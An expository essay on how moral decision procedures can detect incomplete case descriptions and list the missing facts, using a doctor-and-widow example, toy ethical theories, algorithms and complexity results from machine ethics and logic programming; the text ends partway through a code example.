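# When a moral decision procedure can report that it needs more information

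## What it means for a moral procedure to ask for more information

Normative ethics is the part of moral philosophy that studies which acts are right or wrong, and why. Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, followers of Immanuel Kant by the principle on which the agent acts, and other theorists by the agent's intentions or a list of duties. Each of these theories can also serve as a method for deciding cases. Someone describes a situation and applies the theory to the description to get an answer.

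No description of a case is complete. Usually the missing details don't matter. The colour of a doctor's coat, for example, has no bearing on whether the doctor lied. But sometimes the answer depends on a fact the description leaves out, and then the sensible response is to say so and name the missing fact. Moral theories may differ in how far they allow this response, and according to a common view, Kant's ethics never needs it.

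### The doctor and the widow

Take a description that consists of one sentence: "A doctor tells a widow that her husband died without pain." It leaves at least three facts open, each of which may be true or false:

- *b*: the doctor believes that the statement is false;
- *m*: the doctor's aim is to hide a medical mistake;
- *c*: saying it has consequences at least as good as every alternative.

A decision procedure is a step-by-step method for reaching a moral verdict, either "permitted" or "forbidden", on a described case. A description is partial if it leaves some relevant facts open, and a completion fills in all of them. For example, a description of a doctor's action that leaves three true-or-false facts open has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 completions. The same description could fit an honest doctor passing on comforting news or a doctor lying to cover up a botched operation.

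A moral procedure asks for more information when it responds to a partial description with a missing-facts report, which gives no verdict and lists the open facts on which the verdict depends. This report is appropriate exactly when different ways of filling in the open facts would lead to different verdicts.

The three facts roughly match three things that *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) separates in a logic program for judging what people say: whether the speaker believes the words, whether the speaker means to protect or to harm, and what the outcome is. The program's Kantian rules use the first two. One of its consequentialist rules uses the actual outcome, and another uses the outcome the speaker expects.

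### The claim to be tested

According to the common contrast, a consequentialist who hears only the one sentence has to ask about *c*, someone who applies the doctrine of double effect has to ask what the doctor intends, and a Kantian can answer directly. The doctrine of double effect can permit harm as a side effect while forbidding it as an aim or a means.

The part about double effect has good support. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) treats purely mental intentions as crucial in their own right, whatever the consequences. (It also requires the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount, so a user of the doctrine may have to ask about consequences as well.)

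*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) comes closest to giving an argument for the part about Kant. It argues that a consequentialist program needs to know the state of the world before and after an act, and needs a lot of data to evaluate even a single consequence, while a Kantian program evaluates only the structure of the act. This argument supports only the claim that the Kantian needs *fewer* facts. To answer the doctor's case directly, the Kantian would have to need none of the facts left open in it, which is a much stronger claim. The paper also grants that every ethical theory makes its judgements relative to the situation in which someone acts.

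There are also early signs against the stronger claim. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic that forbids a job candidate to murder a rival, and the derivation needs premises about what such a murder would bring about and whether somebody else wants the job. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) holds that Kantians also use consequences, those that would follow if everyone acted the same way. And a plain ban on lying, the rule people most often associate with Kant, gives no answer about the doctor until somebody supplies *b*, because a false statement made in good faith is not a lie.

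### Criterion and procedure

Another problem with the contrast is the words "has to". Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, distinguished two things that a moral theory might offer, an account of what makes acts right and a procedure for making decisions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, connects this distinction with the indirect forms of utilitarianism that Richard Hare and Peter Railton defended. The first is now usually called a criterion of rightness, and it specifies what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can use it to decide. The act-utilitarian criterion, which is roughly *c*, is that an act is right if and only if its utility is no less than that of any alternative.

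Bales wanted to answer critics who called act utilitarianism self-defeating. *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales 1973), which makes the case at length in Polish, uses the critics' example of a drowning man: anyone who stops to compare the consequences of helping and not helping has, in effect, decided not to help. Bales replies that this is an objection to estimating and comparing consequences as a decision procedure, not to the utilitarian criterion of right action. Someone in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether the jump would be fatal would burn to death, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless. A utilitarian may decide by rules of thumb such as "do not lie" if following them generally does more good.

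A utilitarian doctor who follows the rule of thumb needs *b* and can ignore *c*. Only a utilitarian who calculates has to ask about consequences. It is easy to assume that every utilitarian must calculate because, as Brad Hooker notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, the simplest version of act-consequentialism uses the same principle as both the criterion and the everyday procedure.

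Strictly speaking, only a procedure can report that it needs more information, because a criterion of rightness has no output. The criterion still bears on what a good report of missing facts would contain, since, as Bales says, we could at least learn what to look for from a true account of what makes acts right.

How much a request for more information helps depends on how the moral account describes what to look for. Bales discusses an example from Richard Brandt, in which a Frenchman living in wartime England wonders whether to heat his room to 70°F although the government has asked people to stop at 50°F. Act utilitarianism gives a correct answer, which is that he should use the extra gas if and only if doing so would produce at least as much good as any alternative. The Frenchman might fairly complain that this is not what he wanted to know. The answer is much like a report that lists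 one missing fact and describes it only by repeating the criterion.

*c* is an entry of that kind. The doctor cannot look it up, but can find out whether the widow has asked for the truth or will read the post-mortem report, and those facts bear on *c*. Bales's English summary calls what a decision-maker needs "practically helpful descriptions", and that seems a fair standard for missing-facts reports too.

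### Five reasons for giving no verdict

A gap in the description is only one of at least five reasons a procedure can fail to tell an agent what to do.

The gap is the easy case. The doctor's hospital bans all lying, and although *b* is not yet known, someone who learns it can apply the ban.

Two options may also tie. Suppose that every relevant fact is known, and that the doctor could speak to the widow in person or telephone her with equally good results. Both acts are right by the act-utilitarian criterion, since neither is worse than any alternative. The procedure therefore has a verdict on each act and lacks only a way to choose between them, which a coin toss could provide.

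Duties can also conflict. Icard and colleagues take their main case from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Falangists interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade is hiding. Their Kantian rules contain two absolute maxims: do not enable a killing, and do not assert what you believe to be false. An honest answer breaks the first and a lie breaks the second, so every answer Pablo could give is forbidden. To resolve the conflict, he needs a ranking of the two maxims or an exception to one of them, not more facts about the Falangists. Another option, such as keeping silent, might also resolve it, but Icard and colleagues stipulate at this point that he has no better alternative, so adding one would change the case instead of filling a gap in it.

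Sometimes the computation takes too long, as in the drowning man case. Bales also gives a sharper version of the problem. An agent who must choose between A and B can first calculate which is better. But calculating is itself an act, C, so the agent ought to consider whether A, B or C is best. That consideration is a fourth act, D, and so on without end. Extra facts only lengthen the calculation, so the agent needs a quicker procedure or a reason to stop. In practice, long computations and missing facts tend to occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, human beings generally cannot apply utilitarianism by deduction because it demands far too much information, and a person who obtained all that information would still have to work through it.

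Finally, the theory may contain no principle that applies to the case. A moral code that consists only of a ban on lying doesn't settle whether the doctor should visit the widow at all, and no amount of detail about the widow will change that. Richer theories also fail to cover some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes priority rules, which some theories include to settle conflicts among their own elements, as unlikely to cover every contingency. The remedy is to add another principle. Some theories avoid the problem by stipulating that whatever no rule forbids is permitted, as Icard and colleagues do in their model of Benjamin Constant's ethics, where duties admit exceptions. That stipulation always yields a verdict, though one might doubt whether the verdict rests on any assessment of the case.

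A moral decision procedure should report "more information needed" only when a fact is missing. If the problem is a tie, a conflict, a calculation that never ends, or a theory that doesn't cover the case, users who see this message will look for information that wouldn't help.

### Formal Raising and its report of ties

A recent program shows how easily the message that more information is needed ends up in the wrong place. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose that developers build explicit, machine-checkable moral properties into AI systems during development, and they demonstrate the reasoning in a short C program. The program compares two candidate actions and reports which is better, rather than judging single acts.

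Each action comes with a record of true-or-false fields: whether it involves a deliberate lie, endangers human life, discloses private information, and so on. A separate table lists the moral properties with their priorities, from protection of life at 100 down to privacy at 40, with truthfulness at 50. A property may also be "hard", as non-discrimination is in the example table. Write $v_i(a) = 1$ if action $a$ violates property $i$, and 0 if it does not, and let $\pi_i$ be the priority of property $i$. The number of violations at priority level $\Pi$ is then

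$$V_\Pi(a) = \sum_{i:\,\pi_i = \Pi} v_i(a).$$

The comparison runs as follows:

1. If exactly one of the two actions violates a hard property, the other action wins.
2. Otherwise the program goes through the priority levels from the highest down and compares $V_\Pi$ for the two actions. At the first level where the counts differ, the action with fewer violations wins, whatever happens lower down.
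3. If the counts agree at every level, the program returns 0, which a comment in the code glosses as "underdetermined".

In the paper's first example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates protection of life (level 100), and lying violates truthfulness (level 50). The violation counts already differ at level 100, so the procedure selects the lie without an exception for lies that save lives.

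The problem is in step 3. When two alternatives satisfy exactly the same properties, Drechsler and Plump write, the framework reports that "additional information is required". If the doctor now has an honest message to deliver, and can do it in person or by telephone, neither option violates anything. All the counts are zero, and the program reports that it needs additional information. But every field in both records already has a value, so the program has only found a tie between two fully described options.

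A further fact can break the tie, but only by overturning a value already in the record. Suppose the widow takes her calls on a loudspeaker in a crowded shop. The telephone option now discloses private information, its count at level 40 rises to 1, and the visit wins. The original description was wrong, and nothing about the tie showed this. Suppose instead that the widow would much rather hear the news face to face. No field records this and no property depends on it, so the program still returns 0. For her wish to count, someone has to add a principle, such as respecting the wishes of the bereaved, and a field for it to check. A new principle that both options satisfy equally well would leave the tie in place.

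The same output can also hide a conflict of duties. The formula adds up violations within a priority level, so if truthfulness and sparing people grief had the same priority, a painful truth and a kind lie would each score one violation and tie. This does not happen in the paper's table, where each priority belongs to a single property, but the method allows it. Ranking the two duties would resolve the conflict.

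In fairness to Drechsler and Plump, most of this is a matter of wording. They attribute underdetermination to a shortfall in the ethical model, and the remedies they list are to ask a human, add properties, or choose on non-ethical grounds. Their program also reports separately when every option breaks a hard rule. The follow-up, Drechsler and Plump (2026) in *Secure Formal Raising*, has separate outputs for a tie and for the absence of any admissible option, and a distinct value for evidence that is unknown.

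The original program has no such value, so it misses the case in which something really is unknown. When *b* is open in the doctor's sentence, whoever fills in the record must still mark the statement as a deliberate lie or as no lie. The comparison then runs as usual, and if the counts differ at some level, the program returns a winner without reporting that *b* is open.

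## How to test whether a description is complete enough

Formal Raising requires a value for *b*, but a procedure can do better by leaving *b* open and checking whether its two values give different verdicts. If the verdicts are the same, the description is complete enough for that theory. If they differ, the procedure can request the missing fact.

This test works for any theory that returns "permitted" or "forbidden" for every full description. The procedure would still need separate outputs for conflicts between duties and for cases that no principle covers.

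### Settled verdicts

We can write the theory as a function $T$ from full descriptions to verdicts, so $T$ has no value for a partial description $d$. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) similarly model moral principles as functions from a complete state of the world to the permissible options. They note the drawback that applying such a function requires perfect knowledge of the state.

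It does have a value for each completion of $d$. Let $C(d)$ be the set of all completions. The verdict on $d$ is settled if

$$T(x) = T(y) \quad \text{for all } x, y \in C(d),$$

and in that case the procedure can return the common verdict without learning anything more.

Baum and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. If the request has high priority, only answering is permissible. If it has low priority and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charger, only recharging is permissible. Otherwise, both actions are permissible. The robot knows its battery level but not the request's priority, because patients who could state a priority might claim the highest one every time.

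Suppose the battery has enough charge for any task. Answering is then permissible whatever the priority, so this verdict is settled and the robot can set off. The verdict on recharging isn't settled, because recharging is impermissible if the request has high priority. With a nearly empty battery, neither verdict is settled. So the same gap in a description can matter for one act and not for another. (The robot in the paper doesn't ask about the priority. It weighs the possible cases by their probability and by the importance of the principles that apply.)

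### The missing-facts algorithm

When a verdict isn't settled, the procedure should list the open facts that matter. An open fact belongs on the list if changing it alone flips the verdict in at least one completion. In pseudocode:

```
function judge(T, known, open):
    missing = []
    for each fact f in open:
        for each way w of filling in the other open facts:
            if T(known, w, f = true) != T(known, w, f = false):
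                add f to missing
                go on to the next fact
    if missing is empty:
        return T(known, any values for open)   # a verdict
    else:
        return missing                         # a list of facts
```

The output is either a verdict or a non-empty list of facts, which is the missing-facts report, and never both.

The last lines rely on the claim that an empty list means a settled verdict. Suppose the verdict is not settled, so that two completions $x$ and $y$ get different verdicts. If we change the open facts of $x$ to match $y$ one at a time, the verdict must flip at some step. Only one fact changes at that step, and the algorithm puts that fact on the list, so the list is not empty.

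This argument assumes that every combination of open facts is possible. Suppose the description has separate entries for "the doctor believes that the statement is false" and "the doctor believes that the husband died in pain". If each is true exactly when the other is, changing only one produces an impossible case. A procedure that skips impossible cases would then return an empty list even though the verdict isn't settled. Merging the two entries would fix this, as would changing linked facts together. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) addresses a related problem in explaining classifier decisions, using functions that can take a third value, \*, besides 0 and 1.

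### Three theories and one sentence

In the doctor's case, *b* stands for believing that the statement is false, *m* for aiming to hide a mistake, and *c* for consequences at least as good as those of every alternative. Here are three simple theories about such statements:

- T1 forbids the statement if and only if *b*. This is a plain ban on lying.
- T2 forbids it if and only if not *c*. This is act utilitarianism.
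- T3 forbids it if and only if *b* and (*m* or not *c*). This mixed theory forbids a lie that aims to hide a mistake, and also a lie with worse consequences than some alternative, but permits other lies.

The eight completions get these verdicts:

| *b* | *m* | *c* | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| false | false | true | permitted | permitted | permitted |
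| false | true | false | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| false | true | true | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| true | false | false | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| true | false | true | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| true | true | false | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| true | true | true | forbidden | permitted | forbidden |

No theory has the same verdict in all eight rows, so the bare sentence isn't enough to settle the case under any of them. The algorithm returns {*b*} for T1, {*c*} for T2 and {*b*, *m*, *c*} for T3. T3's list includes *m* because the two rows where *b* and *c* are both true differ only in *m* and have different verdicts.

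Small changes in wording have a large effect on the output:

| Description | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor *tells* a widow that her husband died without pain. | {*b*} | {*c*} | {*b*, *m*, *c*} |
| A doctor *lies* to a widow, saying that her husband died without pain. | forbidden | {*c*} | {*m*, *c*} |
| A doctor *lies* to a widow *to hide a medical mistake*. | forbidden | {*c*} | forbidden |
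| A doctor *sincerely* tells a widow that her husband died without pain. | permitted | {*c*} | permitted |
| A doctor *does the most good possible* by telling a widow that her husband died without pain. | {*b*} | permitted | {*b*, *m*} |

If the text says that the doctor lies, T1 gives an answer at once and T2 doesn't. This is mostly because the verb "lies" supplies *b*, rather than because of the common contrast between Kantian and consequentialist ethics. In the last row the text supplies *c* instead, so the utilitarian can answer at once while the opponent of lying has to ask.

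The theories depend on different facts, and each one leads to fewer questions when the wording already supplies the facts it needs. In ordinary language, bans probably lead to fewer questions, because words like "lie", "murder" and "steal" include the facts that a ban needs, while few verbs imply that an act had the best available consequences.

### Sufficient sets

The list {*b*, *m*, *c*} might suggest that a follower of T3 must learn all three facts. In fact one can be enough, because if the doctor turns out to be sincere, the statement is permitted whatever the aim and the consequences. A sufficient set is a smallest group of facts that settles the verdict in this way, where "smallest" means that no fact in it is superfluous. T3 has four:

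- {*b*, *m*} and {*b*, not *c*} each settle the verdict as forbidden.
- {not *b*} and {not *m*, *c*} each settle it as permitted.

A verdict is settled exactly when the known facts include a sufficient set.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use such sets to explain the decisions of classifiers. In one example, a classifier admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of three conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, or have work experience. The rule has nearly the same form as T3, with the exam in place of *b*. One applicant, Greg, passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has low grades. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. Either pair would guarantee his admission even if everything else about him were different.

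Darwiche and Hirth start from a complete application and look for the sets of facts that explain the decision. A procedure with an incomplete description can use these sets to help identify which questions could end the inquiry.

It also helps to know whether a fact on the list is indispensable. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) draws a similar distinction for debates with uncertain arguments. Resolving an uncertainty is relevant if it is needed in some situation, and strongly relevant if it is needed in every situation. For T1, *b* is strongly relevant, since nothing else can settle the verdict. On the bare sentence, T3 has no strongly relevant fact. Even *b* is dispensable, because {not *m*, *c*} settles the verdict without it.

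### The order of questions

A procedure that asks one question at a time should stop once the verdict is settled, and the order of the questions affects how soon that happens. Suppose *b*, *m* and *c* are independent and each is true with probability 1/2.

If a follower of T3 asks about *b* first, the answer "no" ends the inquiry half the time. Otherwise the next question is about *m*. If *m* is true, the statement is forbidden, and if not, *c* decides. The expected number of questions is

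$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 1.75.$$

Asking about *c* first never settles the verdict, so a second question is always necessary. The best choice for it is *b*. A third question, about *m*, is necessary only if *c* and *b* are both true, which gives

$$1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} = 2.25.$$

The advantage of starting with *b* depends on the probabilities. Suppose we know that the doctor says the same comforting thing to nearly every widow, so that *b* is true with a high probability $q$. Starting with *b* then takes $1 + 1.5q$ questions on average. Someone who starts with *c* can ask about *b* next if *c* is false, and about *m* next if *c* is true, which takes 2.25 questions on average whatever $q$ is. So once $q$ is above 5/6, it's better to leave *b* until later, because asking about it first would seldom end the inquiry.

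Some answers are also harder to get than others. Let *b* and *m* cost 1 unit each to find out and *c* cost 10, with even chances again. Asking in the order *b*, *m*, *c* costs 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4 on average, while the order *b*, *c*, *m* costs 1 + 5 + 0.25 = 6.25. Zong, Lehtonen and Rintanen (2026), in *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation*, give a similar example with four facts, one of which costs ten times as much as each of the others. Leaving the expensive fact until last costs 4.5 on average, and asking about it one step earlier costs 6.75. (Whether an answer is worth its cost at all is a further question, which consequentialists in particular have to face.)

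Finding the best order can be very hard for a complicated theory. Zong and colleagues prove that computing the lowest possible expected cost is at least as hard as counting the completions that make a formula true, a problem for which no efficient method is known. They take a formula $\varphi$ with $n$ facts that cost $1/(2n)$ each, add a fact $z$ that costs $2^n$, and ask whether $\varphi$ and $z$ are both true. The lowest expected cost comes from checking $z$ only after $\varphi$ turns out to be true. If all $2^n$ completions are equally likely and $\varphi$ is true in $N$ of them, $z$ adds $2^n \times N/2^n = N$ to the expected cost. The other facts add at most 1/2, so rounding the lowest expected cost down to a whole number gives $N$.

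T3 is much easier because its condition for permission, "not *b*, or else not *m* and *c*", mentions each fact only once. According to *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013), an exact algorithm finds the best order for formulas of this form in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's size.

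### One violation forbids, but permission needs every check

Many moral codes are lists of bans, such as "do not lie, do not steal, do not break promises". Let $v_1, \dots, v_k$ be the facts that an act violates the first ban, the second ban, and so on up to ban $k$. The code forbids the act if and only if

$$v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_k.$$

Each violation is by itself a sufficient set for "forbidden", so one fact is enough to forbid an act. The only sufficient set for "permitted" contains the absence of all $k$ violations, so permitting an act requires $k$ facts.

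If each violation has an independent probability $p$, and the procedure checks the bans one by one until it finds a violation, the expected number of checks is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} (1-p)^i = \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{p}.$$

With ten bans and an even chance of violating each, the procedure makes just under 2 checks on average. But most ordinary acts violate none of the bans. With $p = 0.01$, the average rises to about 9.6 checks, so the procedure nearly always goes through the whole list.

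The claim that an ethics of rules can answer at once holds when the description mentions a violation. When it mentions none, the procedure should list every ban whose violation the text doesn't rule out, unless the user adopts the closed-world assumption, which treats unmentioned violations as absent.

A single ban with several conditions has the opposite asymmetry. If a rule forbids only lies that aim to hide a mistake, either not *b* or not *m* is enough to permit the statement, but forbidding it takes both *b* and *m*. T3 contains such conditions, so {not *b*} alone can permit the statement, but no single fact can forbid it.

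### How long the test can take

With $n$ open true-or-false facts, there are $2^n$ completions, which is about a million for 20 facts and about a billion for 30. Baum and colleagues allow facts with more than two values. There can then be as many completions as the product of the number of values each open fact can take.

A program can make two logical checks instead of going through all of these one by one. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, a paper on analysing computer programs, describes such a procedure. For a moral theory, the program would first check whether the known facts logically imply that the act is forbidden, and then whether they imply that it is permitted. If they imply neither, the verdict isn't settled. Software for logical reasoning can often do these checks quickly.

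In the worst case, however, every known method takes exponential time. Two completions with different verdicts are a short proof that a verdict isn't settled, but there is generally no comparably short proof that it is. Testing whether a verdict is settled is coNP-complete when the theory is an arbitrary logical formula, and testing whether a given fact belongs on the missing-facts list is NP-complete.

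Daphne Odekerken reports similar results in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023). She studies arguments about crime reports when some information is still missing. A conclusion is stable if its status would be the same however the missing information were filled in, and a piece of information is relevant if learning it could help make the conclusion stable. For the cautious standard of acceptance that the Dutch police prefer, testing whether an argument is stably accepted is coNP-complete, and the corresponding test of relevance is NP-complete.

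These worst cases did not prevent the police from using the method. Since September 2019, their website has had a system for people who think they are victims of online trade fraud. It has 43 rules, 30 facts that it can ask about, and 7 conclusions to test. The system reads the complaint and checks whether all seven conclusions are stable. If they aren't, it asks about the first relevant fact in an order set by experts, and repeats this until they are. Its conclusions are about fraud rather than moral permissibility, but the procedure is essentially the missing-facts algorithm with one question at a time. Odekerken writes that hundreds of people use the system every day.

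For a plain list of bans, the test is easy even in theory. The procedure looks for a known violation and, if it finds none, returns the bans that might still turn out to be violated.

### Kleene's three-valued logic

A cheaper test uses the three-valued logic of the mathematician Stephen Kleene, which adds the value "unknown" to "true" and "false". Benson, Komarath and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity and Query Complexity under Uncertainty*, set out its rules:

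- "*x* and *y*" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown.
- "*x* or *y*" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown.
- "Not *x*" is unknown if *x* is unknown.

A program can evaluate a theory's formula with these rules in a single pass, however many facts are open. If the result is "true" or "false", the verdict is settled. But the result can be "unknown" even when every way of filling in the open facts gives the same verdict.

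Suppose that a hospital's code has separate clauses for two kinds of lie, perhaps because they carry different penalties. One clause forbids lies that hide a mistake and the other forbids lies that don't. The code as a whole forbids a statement if and only if

$$(b \land m) \lor (b \land \lnot m).$$

This is equivalent to *b*. Suppose the description includes the doctor's lie but leaves *m* open. The verdict is "forbidden" whether *m* is true or false. But in Kleene's logic, "*b* and *m*" and "*b* and not *m*" are both unknown, so the whole formula is too, and the doctor would face a pointless question about motives. This happens because the rules treat the two occurrences of *m* as if they could vary separately. For the same reason, as *Small Hazard-free Transducers* (2018) notes, even "*x* or not *x*" need not be true.

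Circuit designers have the same problem with unstable electrical signals. *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits* (2017) says a circuit has a hazard at an input if it outputs "unknown" there even though every way of resolving the unknown signals gives the same result. T3 as written above has no hazards, because each fact appears only once in its formula.

One way to remove hazards is to rewrite the theory as a list of all its sufficient sets for "forbidden", joined by "or". If the known facts settle the verdict as forbidden, they include one of those sets, so that entry is true. If they settle it as permitted, every entry contains something known to be false, since otherwise some completion would make an entry true. For the hospital's code, the list has only one entry, *b*.

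The list can be very long for other theories. *Karchmer-Wigderson Games for Hazard-free Computation* (2021) credits the engineer David Huffman with proving that every true-or-false function has a hazard-free circuit, and notes that he already saw the number of components grow considerably in his examples.

A hazard is a fairly harmless error for a moral procedure because it leads to an unnecessary question, never a wrong verdict. One of Odekerken's faster algorithms errs in the same direction. It flags every unstable conclusion but sometimes classifies a stable one as unstable.

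### When nobody can answer the question

Some questions can't be answered. The doctor may have died, for example, so that nobody can find out *b*. The procedure should then record *b* as unanswerable, so that it doesn't request it again, and go on with the other facts. Under T3 the verdict may still be settled. If the doctor had no mistake to hide and the statement had the best consequences, the statement was permitted whether or not it was a lie. Otherwise the verdict depends on *b* and can never be settled.

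Benson and colleagues study how many more questions a procedure may need if some answers can be "unknown". For some functions, it needs far more. For example, a code might use ten yes-or-no facts to determine which of 1,024 types a case belongs to, and a separate fact for each type to determine whether disclosure is allowed. If every question has an answer, eleven questions are enough, ten to find the type and one to find whether disclosure is allowed for that type. If all ten answers are "unknown", the case could belong to any type. The verdict is still settled if it is the same for all 1,024 types, but the procedure has to check every type to confirm this, which brings the total to 1,034 questions in the worst case.

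This doesn't happen with monotone functions, where changing a fact from false to true can only move the output in one direction. Benson and colleagues show that, for these functions, allowing "unknown" as an answer increases the number of questions by at most a constant factor. A list of bans is monotone, because another violation can never make a forbidden act permitted. T3 is also monotone if we replace *c* with its opposite.

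### Three principles for a robot's plans

T1, T2 and T3 are toy theories. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) formally defines three moral principles for a program that plans a robot's actions. A reader can tell from the definitions which facts each principle depends on.

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$ that leads from a starting state to a final state $s_n$. A function $u$ assigns a number to every action and fact. An action or fact is bad if its number is negative. The value of a state is the sum of the numbers of its facts. A plan causes a fact if the fact is true in the final state and is an effect of some action in the plan.

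| Principle | A plan is permissible if and only if | What someone must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Act-deontology | no action in it is bad | the actions in the plan, and whether each is bad in itself |
| Utilitarianism | its final state is at least as good as every reachable state | the final state, every other reachable state, and the numbers for the facts in them |
| Do-no-harm | it causes no bad fact | the facts in the final state, which of them are bad, and the effects of the plan's actions |

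Each of the three conditions is a list of bans. A single bad action, better reachable state or harm caused makes a plan impermissible, so showing that a plan is permissible requires checking the whole list. This list tends to be longest for utilitarianism, since it includes every state the agent could have brought about.

Krarup and colleagues apply the principles to the trolley problem. A trolley will kill five people on the main track unless a man pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. They assign −5 to the death of the five and +5 to their survival, −1 to the death of the one and +1 to that person's survival, and 0 to both pulling the lever and refraining. Pulling leads to a state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and refraining leads to one worth −5 + 1 = −4. Pulling is therefore permissible under act-deontology and utilitarianism, but not under do-no-harm.

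To apply the missing-facts test, suppose the description doesn't say whether anyone is on the side track. Under utilitarianism, pulling the lever is permissible either way, because it leads to a state worth 4 if someone is there and 6 if not, while refraining leads to a state worth −4. Under do-no-harm, the verdict depends on the missing fact, because pulling the lever harms someone only if the side track is occupied.

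Now suppose the text mentions the person on the side track but doesn't say whether the five are on the main track. Do-no-harm forbids pulling in either case, but the utilitarian verdict is no longer settled. If the main track is empty, refraining leads to a state worth 5 + 1 = 6 and pulling to one worth 4, so pulling is impermissible.

| Open fact | Act-deontology on pulling | Utilitarianism on pulling | Do-no-harm on pulling |
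|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone on the side track? | permitted | permitted | asks for this fact |
| Are the five on the main track? | permitted | asks for this fact | forbidden |

Utilitarianism depends on more facts than do-no-harm does, but in the first row utilitarianism can give an answer without more information and do-no-harm can't. A procedure that depends on more facts is more likely to need more information overall, though it may not need any in a particular case.

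Act-deontology needs neither fact, but it can't always answer at once, because it still requires an adequate description of the action. In the bridge version of the problem, a man can stop the trolley by putting something very heavy in front of it, and the only heavy thing at hand is another man. If the description stops at "something very heavy", act-deontology has no settled verdict, because pushing a man off a bridge counts as bad in itself and pushing a rock presumably doesn't. This problem doesn't arise in the lever case because whoever wrote the model had already labelled pulling the lever as neutral.

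The program by Krarup and colleagues already produces part of what a missing-facts report needs. To explain why a plan with three actions is impermissible, it first computes every minimal set of facts that would make the plan impermissible: the first action is bad, the second is bad, or the third is bad. It then discards the sets that aren't true of the actual plan and presents the rest as reasons. The full list of sets, before any are discarded, shows which facts to find out.

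However, the program cannot use them this way, because its planning language requires every variable in a state to have a value. Whoever sets up the trolley case has to decide whether a person is on the side track before the planner can start.

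## Programs that fill the gap without saying so

Like the robot planner, most programs for moral evaluation need a value for every fact, even when the description leaves some facts open. In Formal Raising, which has true-or-false fields, whoever enters the case supplies the missing values. Many other programs fill them in automatically. They return a verdict on any input, including the bare sentence about the doctor and the widow, and the verdict looks just like one based on full information.

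### The closed-world assumption

Programs that fill the gap automatically usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false unless the program can find or derive it. In an example from a textbook section, artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, the user lists the electrical switches that are up, and the program concludes that all the others are down. Under the open-world assumption, it could conclude nothing about a switch the user didn't mention.

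A construction known as Clark's completion makes this precise. Suppose a program's rules make $a$ true if $b_1$ is true, or if $b_2$ is true, and so on up to $b_n$. The completion replaces "if" with "if and only if":

$$a \leftrightarrow b_1 \lor \dots \lor b_n.$$

If no rule or stated fact has $a$ as its conclusion, the right-hand side is empty and $a$ is false. In practice, programs use negation as failure, which means they try to prove $a$ and accept "not $a$" if every attempt fails.

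In this style, T1, the plain ban on lying, needs only two rules:

```
forbidden if b
permitted if not forbidden
```

Given the bare sentence, the program first tries to prove *b*, that the doctor believes the statement is false. It fails because the sentence uses "tells" and not "lies", so it treats *b* as false. The program then can't prove "forbidden" either, and the last rule returns "permitted". This verdict depends on two defaults, that *b* is false unless proved and that an act is permitted unless shown to be forbidden. If someone later adds *b*, the program withdraws its verdict and returns "forbidden". Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, because new information can remove an earlier conclusion.

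For the three toy theories, the closed-world assumption makes *b*, *m* and *c* all false, which is the first row in the table of eight completions. T1 and T3 permit the statement and T2 forbids it. T2's verdict is especially odd, because T2 forbids the statement only because nobody said the consequences were at least as good as those of every alternative. People rarely say this about anything, so a utilitarian program with this default would forbid most of what they describe.

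The verdicts also depend on how the programmer names the facts. Suppose the program has an entry *s* for "the doctor is sincere" instead of *b*, and the ban becomes "forbidden if not *s*". The bare sentence doesn't supply *s*, so the program now classifies the statement as forbidden.

Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski give a similar example from a court in *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*. Tom is charged, and the only rule is that anyone who is charged and guilty is convicted. Under a version of the closed-world assumption, the program concludes that Tom is not convicted. If the rule says "not innocent" instead of "guilty", that conclusion no longer follows, although the two are supposed to mean the same thing. In the doctor's case, a programmer can make any of the eight rows the default by choosing whether to name each fact or its opposite.

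### A second kind of negation

Logic programs don't have to work this way. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation because traditional logic programming could not deal directly with incomplete information. If we write −*b* when the program can establish that *b* is false, T3 becomes:

```
forbidden if b and m
forbidden if b and −c
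permitted if −b
permitted if −m and c
ask       if not forbidden and not permitted
```

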